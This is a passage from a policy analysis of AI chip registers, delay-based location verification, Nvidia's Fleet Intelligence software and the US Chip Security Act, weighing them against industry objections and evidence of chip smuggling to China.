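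Shavit's inspectors would have more to do at each check, because they would also read the chip's logs and look for tampering. He estimated that, for a world stock of 10 million chips, 232,000 checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the nuclear agency's 280 in 2021.

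A sample of 150 is good for detecting that chips are missing but bad for estimating how many. In the example, inspectors would expect to find three chips missing, which would be consistent with a total of anywhere from about 200 to nearly 3,000. They would then need a much fuller count to narrow that range. Even if all 150 chips were in place, several hundred others could still be missing.

These figures hold only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a substitute. If they recognised only half of the substitutes, 150 checks would find a gap 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. If they recognised none, no sample would be large enough. US prosecutors allege that smugglers have shown inspectors dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check its labels for tampering.

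The inspectors also have to choose the serial numbers themselves and give the owner little time to respond. Shavit would let owners send the selected chips to a neutral site, so that companies with secrets to protect do not have to let inspectors into their data centres. That is a reasonable concession, but a long deadline would let an owner fetch a chip from a hidden site, present it and put it back.

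Baker would also have inspectors count the chips in a server room and look for any that the owner had not declared there.

American inspectors currently have no suitable list to draw from. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many it still has. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventories. The exception is for approved foreign data centres, called Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending these requirements to other buyers would be a modest first step towards a register.

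### Chips that a register would miss

A new register would be weakest on chips sold before it began. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them. Manufacturers have sold many more since. If an owner left 1,000 chips out of the opening stock and kept them hidden, the account would still balance every year. The past sales records that Scher and colleagues would collect might reveal some of these older chips, but would be less useful for chips that owners had resold.

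Whether the older chips matter depends on what the register is for. Shavit expects them to become less important as newer chips get faster, but Sastry and colleagues note that developers need less computing power each year to reach any given level of ability. Old chips will therefore be of little use to a company racing to build the most capable model, but they may become more useful to someone who wants a model with a particular dangerous ability. A register that starts now is better suited to Belfield's concern with the frontier than to keeping everyone below a fixed level of ability.

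Factories in countries that do not join are a more lasting problem. Belfield relies on the supply chain being concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's Ascend chips, is outside this group. If China joined, inspectors could apply Baker's factory checks to SMIC. If it did not, the register would cover foreign chips sold lawfully to China, but outsiders would have to estimate how many chips China produced itself.

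Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years if not decades away from a home-grown supply chain. That may be true of the best chips, but Huawei doesn't need to match Nvidia to add large numbers of useful chips to the world's stock. His main penalty, cutting off the supply of registered chips, could also widen the gap in the register, because China would then have to buy more unregistered chips from Huawei.

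A register of buildings would help a little by giving inspectors a list of places where unregistered chips could be running, though only in countries that agreed to draw one up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments might register every data centre using more than 1 megawatt, enough power for about 1,000 H100s, even if it has no AI chips today. There are thousands or tens of thousands of such sites.

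### Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chips

Malaysia plans to require a limited form of national disclosure by law. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to report how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) they import. The government also wants to know where each data centre is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were already operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which relayed a report by the national news agency, Bernama.

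The minister justified the plan by saying that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later sent them abroad. Malaysia had already introduced requirements for the export and transit of advanced AI chips of US origin in July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). But an export rule is difficult to enforce if officials don't know how many chips came in or where they went.

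The case of Speedmatrix shows how little basis the government had for acting. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that imported more processors than were listed at its sites. On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix over claims that it had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law would apply if a company bought GPUs for its own data centres. Less than two weeks later he said officials were checking the company's position and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

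By then the plan had also narrowed. In a written reply to a Malaysian newspaper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Johari said that operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. This makes sense if the purpose is to satisfy the US government, but it would not give Malaysia a full count of its AI chips. The ministry had no details yet about the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said this was understandable because operators had never had to provide this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies that only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

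Malaysia would record chip imports but might have no physical count to check them against. Electricity use is a poor substitute for a count, partly because chips don't necessarily draw their full rated power, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out. The minister had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without either, an operator that had imported 5,000 GPUs and shipped 1,000 abroad could go on declaring 5,000. The Digital Ministry, which is drafting the bill, expects to put it before Parliament in 2027, so there is still time to add both requirements.

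## The case for checking exported chips' location remotely

If an operator in Malaysia declares 5,000 chips and nobody visits to count them, officials could still query the chips over the internet. Location verification uses technical checks like this to find out whether a chip is in the country or site where it is supposed to be. Most supporters want it for enforcing US export controls. They think a company that sells chips to a Malaysian buyer should be able to show a year later that the chips have not gone on to China. This requires less precise locations than a register would, because the seller only has to show that a chip is outside a few forbidden countries, not which building it is in.

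### Why supporters want checks after the sale

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist set out the enforcement case in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security. One of their main concerns is how little money the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has. They estimate that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double what the agency spends on export enforcement in a year. BIS can't send people to every data centre that has bought American chips. An automatic location check could cover every chip with a network connection and free inspectors to investigate the ones that fail.

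Grunewald and Fist propose that, as a condition of importing controlled chips, BIS require owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. BIS could do this through its normal export licences. Because each chip has its own identity, a failed check would also help investigators work out which exporter sold it and who handled it afterwards. Investigators would need to know who was supposed to have the chip, so CNAS also recommends that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner. These notices would give BIS most of a chip register, though only for controlled chips abroad.

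The checks would also show how much smuggling there is. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an American AI-risk non-profit, cites only the median in its endorsement of the Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject. The fund backs the bill because it considers location verification a proven technology that needs no kill switch, back door or new hardware.

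The bill's sponsors come from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that China's AI still depends heavily on American technology and on illicit ways of getting it, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The White House has also shown interest, telling the government in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to explore location features on advanced chips.

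### How the delay in a reply limits the distance

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS can't reliably locate a chip in a data centre, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. The method Grunewald describes there instead measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back.

The check begins at a landmark, a trusted server in a known place. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 310 kilometres away. The landmark records the time and sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends back the signature. The landmark records the time again. It then uses a matching public key, which anyone may know, to confirm that the chip's private key produced the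 signature.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. This gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometres per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply to a Singapore landmark within 19 milliseconds would show that the chip is not on the island.

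The real round trip to Kuala Lumpur would take longer than the 3.1 milliseconds that the distance implies, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A 6-millisecond reply would show only that the chip was within 600 kilometres of the landmark, an area that includes Singapore and part of Sumatra. That would satisfy an export official worried about China, but it wouldn't show a Malaysian official whether the chip had left the country.

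Additional landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance from each one. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur received a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 200 kilometres of it, which rules out Singapore.

The method is weakest near a border. For a data centre in northern Vietnam 100 kilometres from China, even a landmark next door would need a reply within 1 millisecond to rule out the chip being in China. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a CSET assessment that the method could hardly be more precise than about 20 kilometres (a round trip of 0.2 milliseconds), even in the best conditions. At that precision, two data centres in the same city would usually be indistinguishable.

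### Why a smuggler can't speed up the reply

Suppose the buyer has secretly moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A signal through fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. The buyer could leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the challenge, but that computer would have to forward it to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Preparing signatures in advance wouldn't work either, because each challenge is a new random number.

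A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection, since any computer on the route can delay a message. An honest owner with a slow connection might have to improve it or let an inspector visit.

Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre, so someone with a private microwave link could reply from farther away than the fibre calculation allows. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed. A 10-millisecond reply would then mean only that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres, and the Singapore landmark would need a reply within about 13 milliseconds to exclude Hainan. The verifier can safely subtract from the reply time only the shortest time the chip could need to sign, because subtracting more would make a distant chip look closer.

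The measurement locates the chip's private key, so it locates the chip only as long as nobody can extract the key. If the buyer extracted it, a laptop in Kuala Lumpur could sign every challenge on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen, and the landmark's measurements would look normal. If every chip has a different key, stealing one key compromises only one chip, but a design flaw could expose a whole generation of chips.

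James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says Nvidia's documentation shows that the necessary keys are already in its processors. Supporters therefore think new software or firmware would be enough. But a smuggler has the chip and can work on it for months, so the key has to withstand physical attacks as well as network attacks. El Español describes an experiment that identified individual H200s by tiny manufacturing differences. This might make it harder to pass off another machine as the chip, even with a stolen key.

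Supporters expect the rest of the system to be cheap, although the industry disputes this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. According to Transformer, the institute's researchers think the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and the whole system could be ready in as little as six months.

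### What it means when a chip does not reply

A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet can't respond to a remote location check, so the lack of a response doesn't show where it is. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong to enter mainland China presumably wouldn't have responded, although nobody had hidden them. Some owners also keep machines off the internet for security.

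Smuggled chips probably won't reply either. Someone who has smuggled a chip to Shenzhen has no reason to connect it to a landmark, so officials should expect some chips to stop replying and very few replies to come from China. A missing reply is more useful to officials if the checks are mandatory. Owners can ignore voluntary checks, but under the licence condition that Grunewald and Fist propose, an owner whose chip doesn't reply has failed to prove that it is outside China and would have to account for it.

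Suppose a company has 5,000 chips and 4,940 of them reply to a remote check. Inspectors visit and ask to see the other 60. They find 45 in a storeroom but can't find the last 15. The check showed which serial numbers to ask for, so the inspectors didn't have to examine the other 4,940 chips, though it could not have located the missing 15. If the company has to run the check every month, inspectors would also learn of the problem within weeks.

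A prompt reply, like an entry in a register, doesn't show who is using the chip. The system also covers only the chips that officials know to ask about.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it had built monitoring software that could do part of this job by indicating which country a chip was in. An Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with the company's servers, and would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia presented the product mainly as a way for data-centre operators to keep their machines running well. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it could read data from the chips but not control them.

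Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free of charge, under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent records the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory and errors, along with details of the server, its software and its network connections. It normally sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see the whole fleet on one screen. Nvidia also provides an offline mode in which the agent writes the data to local files (Nvidia, 2026).

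Once a day, or on request, the service can also run an attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The agent collects measurements from the chip, which signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Customers can also enrol older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and, since a later update, the still older A100, but the service can't attest any of these.

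Attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, and Nvidia's public documents are much vaguer about location. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers themselves assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. According to the release notes for *Fleet Intelligence*, the agent has managed these zones automatically since version 1.4.1. The notes, which run to version 1.9, also mention a location field and inventory reports digitally signed by Nvidia. They list no feature that checks location by signal delay, and the delay measurements added in version 1.5 are for troubleshooting.

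Nvidia may still measure delay for this purpose elsewhere in the service, as it told Reuters it would. Whether it does matters a great deal, because a signed report proves only that Nvidia's service issued it and that nobody has altered it since. If the location came from the customer's own settings, the signature would not make it more reliable.

Two smaller entries in the Nvidia notes matter for counting chips with this software. Version 1.3 fixed an error that gave duplicate serial numbers for one model, the GB200. Version 1.7 let customers remove machines automatically after a period offline, but the removed machines still appear in inventory reports. This is good for export enforcement, because an inspector would most want to ask about those machines.

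### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

An optional tool is little use against smugglers, who can choose not to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* adds that Nvidia could not switch off a smuggled chip even if it found one, though it could probably use the data to trace how the chip reached its location.

Nvidia first pressed companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies there had to enrol to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At that point Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

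On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* says neoclouds will also have to provide more information about where their chips are for US government audits. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment to check that the chips are still there. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate.

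Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would verify a location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. It also disclosed no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*. Its strongest threat is presumably to stop selling chips to a neocloud that refuses. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. The threat would matter much less to a shell company that wanted only one shipment. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, and smugglers can buy through resellers and other businesses.

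Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 of its data-centre chips. That is a small share of what it has sold. In October 2025 Huang put total sales of the Hopper generation at about 4 million chips. 100,000 would be 2.5 per cent of that total, and a smaller share once Blackwell sales are included. Megaspeed alone had imported more than 100,000 processors. Some of the covered chips may never have left the United States, since Nvidia names Lambda, an American cloud company, as an early customer. Coverage should grow once the new requirement takes effect.

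### What anyone outside Nvidia has tested

The description of what Fleet Intelligence can do comes from Nvidia. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outside researchers can read it, but the service that evaluates the data runs on Nvidia's servers. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to senators on 3 December, Huang (2026) said the company had "developed and deployed" the technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, though he added that no company could stop smuggling alone. The number of chips covered is evidence of deployment, but as TecnoAndroid says, it doesn't measure how well the tool works against diversion.

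The delay method has some support from outside the company. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s using Google cloud servers as landmarks. This is good evidence that the measurement works on chips already in use, and that a verifier could start with rented servers. It doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag honest owners across thousands of sites, or whether an owner with a laboratory could extract a key. To find out, Nvidia or BIS could give some chips to an independent team, let it try to fake their location, and publish the results. Until someone does this, the Action Fund's word "proven" is fair for the basic measurement but too strong for a system that smugglers are trying to defeat.

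The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. The bill would also accept site inspections and statements from companies, so agreeing that its requirements are feasible doesn't necessarily mean agreeing that remote checks are.

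### The Chip Security Act

Foster planned to verify where chips are after their sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a matching bill. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the bill would have required chipmakers, within 180 days of it becoming law, to include location-verification technology in their products before exporting them.

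In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the bill by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not force companies to add location tracking or a remote shut-off to their chips, and that it allows some existing business practices to count as security mechanisms. The Secretary of Commerce could also, after consulting other departments, waive parts of the bill that threatened American competitiveness.

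Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible on the date of enactment. It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would qualify.

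The Commerce Department could therefore comply without sending any challenges to chips. Some supporters describe a stricter law than the committee's text. Before Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The text permits such tagging but does not require it. It also appears to leave out chips that are already abroad, unless they change hands or cross another border.

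The reporting duty may be the strongest part of the bill. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to issue a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location. If the department chose remote checks, companies would eventually have to report a chip that stopped replying, even if nobody could show that it had gone to China.

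Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because the department would have two years to assess them and, if it decided to require them, up to two more years to do so. The original version allowed one year for the assessment and obliged the department to require any mechanism it found appropriate.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The criticism is sound and applies equally to checks on a register. Rehman also wants to require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which one clause only allows it to do. That record would be close to a register of new exports, and the department would know which chips to check.

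By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December they secured the last approval they needed, from Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the bill had changed little in the negotiations. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package before the president could sign it. If the bill becomes law that month with the committee's deadlines intact, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms and until December 2030 to require stronger ones.

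## The case against mandatory chip tracking

Nvidia resisted mandatory tracking for more than a year before announcing its own requirement for foreign neoclouds. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, worries instead that Washington could use American chips against their Chinese owners. The industry's doubts about feasibility are hard to defend now that researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, but the other objections would remain even if the checks worked perfectly.

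### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made the security argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published by the company in August 2025. If every chip contained a switch that let its manufacturer or a government turn it off remotely, anyone who stole the code for the switch or found a flaw in it could turn off other people's chips too. Nvidia's processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so the damage could go well beyond AI companies. Reber compares this to buying a car from a dealership that keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A chip's owner couldn't remove the switch, because it would be part of the hardware.

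Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have had access to the keys and so to people's messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government eventually abandoned it. He argues that the mere existence of the back door damaged users' confidence.

These are good arguments against a remote off-switch, but a location check doesn't need one, since nothing in the exchange of messages can stop the chip from working. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point reply to the bill's critics, adds that the software would not read a customer's data or models, as the Clipper Chip could have done. It also quotes a clause under which nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".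 (A geofence would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.)

Technical experts generally think engineers can build a location check without a kill switch. Security specialists cited by TRT World say the check need not compromise the chip or customers' confidentiality. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a brief informed by interviews with seven professors, calls delay-based checks practical, though the professors did not write it and may not share its conclusions. A separate IAPS study of the same title finds that software alone could probably verify a chip's location.

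Some risk would remain, because any program with a network connection and access to a chip's private key gives attackers one more target. Data-centre operators already accept a similar risk when they use remote attestation.

The Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as conceding that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". This is a little unfair, because Reber wrote of "optional software features", and a legally required check is not optional. But Nvidia can no longer rely much on that distinction, because it now intends to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds.

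The proposal Reber attacked was real. In May 2025 Bill Foster, who later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, planned a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from booting, according to Reuters. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that next year he will propose making each advanced chip verify a licence before it connects. Reber's objections apply fully to that plan. Opponents can reasonably fear that a tracking law would make the plan easier to pass, because chips would already be checking in and Congress would only have to add a penalty for failing to do so. The current bill's clause against kill switches would not bind a later Congress.

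### Buyers who might turn to Huawei

Nvidia can lose sales if buyers merely suspect that its chips have a back door. In the summer of 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had one, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied it. Soon afterwards, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert. These devices were in the shipments and weren't part of the chips' design, but a wary buyer may not care about the difference.

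The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, says tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". Jensen Huang said in December 2025 that Chinese customers would not accept degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He was talking about performance, but a buyer might well regard a chip that reports to an American server as degraded too. If such buyers chose Huawei, the United States would lose the sale and be unable to track the computing power, since Huawei's chips would not be in an American register.

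Supporters, including the Center for AI Safety, reply that if officials can't tell where chips go, they will block sales to whole regions, which gives those countries a much stronger reason to look for other suppliers than tracking does. The Center adds that China can't yet make enough chips to meet world demand. The US government has since done roughly what this reply predicts. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. An honest company in Kuala Lumpur would probably prefer a monthly location check to a licence application, but the reply is weakened by the fact that BIS could demand both.

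Nvidia has also used Huawei's progress to argue that Chinese buyers no longer need to smuggle its chips. That is hard to believe while American prosecutors are charging people with smuggling them. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes one case involving servers worth $300 million. Smugglers would have little reason to take that risk if their customers were content with Huawei's chips.

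### The burden on lawful customers

US officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON, a Bangkok company accused of sending servers on to China, didn't have the data-centre space to run what it had bought. An Nvidia spokesperson answered that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America", and that servers help a young company raise money and find space. If officials treated every purchase made before the buyer had a building as suspicious, new companies would struggle to buy chips, and the large cloud companies would face less competition.

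This is a fair point about how data centres get built, and location checks would only partly address it. If a startup's servers are sitting in a warehouse while the company waits for an electricity connection, they can't respond to the checks, so nobody could tell them from smuggled servers without visiting.

Even a small rate of innocent failures could put most of the burden on honest owners. Suppose a million exported chips must respond to a monthly check, and 20,000 of them are in China and never respond. If 3 per cent of the other 980,000 also miss the deadline because of repairs, storage or bad connections, officials will have 49,400 unresponsive chips to investigate. Of those, 29,400, or about 60 per cent, will belong to honest owners. Inspections would be more manageable than these numbers suggest, since one visit could clear hundreds of chips in the same building.

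The trade associations also point out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill lets these sites use on-site audits instead, or certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. An American cloud company could certify its own site in Malaysia, while a Malaysian startup would need an audit. Audits are also likely to cost more. Jacob Feldgoise tells Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that researchers at CSET compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than remote checks. The bill therefore favours large American firms over small foreign ones, which is close to Nvidia's complaint.

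The associations also demand that someone validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. This demand is less reasonable, because nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds might supply some of the missing evidence.

Critics also doubt that lawful customers would get much security in return, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. To address that gap, supporters have to rely on separate rules about who may rent chips.

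### What a register would tell its keeper

A register of the world's AI chips would show how much computing power each country had, who owned it and how fast it was growing. Its keeper might learn that a foreign defence ministry had bought 20,000 chips long before anyone saw what the ministry did with them. This would be useful intelligence about allies as well as rivals. The keeper could also use the register to pressure a country, for example by holding up licences or software updates for its most important clusters. Reber's parking brake raises the same worry, since it leaves the seller with some control over something it has already sold.

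The Center for AI Safety replies that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This should not reassure a foreign government much, because American investigators can ask American companies for their records. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* Some supporters also want more than the bill requires. IAPS, for example, suggests combining location checks with a centralised chip registry.

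Collecting less would be a better answer. A location accurate to about 50 miles, the figure the Center for AI Safety gives, is enough for most export checks and would rarely identify the building. A host government could keep the detailed list itself and answer specific questions from Washington. Malaysia's planned disclosure law could become such an arrangement. A register that supported a limit on training would be harder to keep secret, because the other parties would want to see the whole list.

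The fear of coercion is a weaker objection to a register alone. Washington can already cut off a country's supply, and it imposed its November licence requirements without a list of the chips in the five countries. A register would help it choose its targets more precisely. A licence that each chip had to verify before running would give Washington a new power to disable chips that a country had already paid for.

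### From "no evidence" to an admission

For a long time Nvidia also argued, more simply, that there was no smuggling to find. On 17 May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. That November he said Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". Sampling known data centres was unlikely to settle the matter, because smugglers would presumably have sent the chips elsewhere.

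By early October 2026 the company had changed its claim, saying that authorities and the press had identified only "insignificant diversion". Infobae reports that it also called this diversion a drop in the ocean beside the capacity China already had. The company was now conceding that some diversion had happened and disputing only the amount. Its claim also covered only detected cases, which Tavenner and Feldgoise treat as a minimum. Later that month Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's processors. The company afterwards said it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*.

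On 1 December, Huang spent most of the day answering questions from two House committees in private. The committees have not released the transcript, and the lawmakers' accounts differ in emphasis. A press release from the Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*.

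Two days later he said it in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. But he also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after it could not carry out some shipment inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He told one senator that he had first suspected diversion "around 2025", the year of his firmest denials. When Elizabeth Warren challenged those denials, he replied that his statements had been truthful, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

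The admission is credible because it was against his company's interest, but he was stating a belief and didn't say how many chips are missing. Nvidia could still say the number is small. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That suggests a serious enforcement problem, but it doesn't by itself refute the claim of "insignificant diversion", because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia has not necessarily been diverted.

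The change most weakens the argument that lawful customers would bear a burden for no good reason. It also undermines Nvidia's assurance in March 2026, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, that the existing enforcement mechanisms were "rigorous and effective". Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked in his opening statement on 3 December whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators who share his doubts should worry about the bill's provision for company certification, since Nvidia's assurances about its customers have proved unreliable.

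The amount of smuggling does not change the dangers of a kill switch, Huawei's appeal to suspicious buyers, or the power a register would give its keeper. Huang's testimony even helps the industry in one respect, because if chips leak out three sales after they leave Nvidia, the company is badly placed to catch the smugglers on its own. That is a reason to make resellers report each sale, which the Chip Security Act's location checks would not do.

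## How chips have escaped the records: smuggling, resale and remote use

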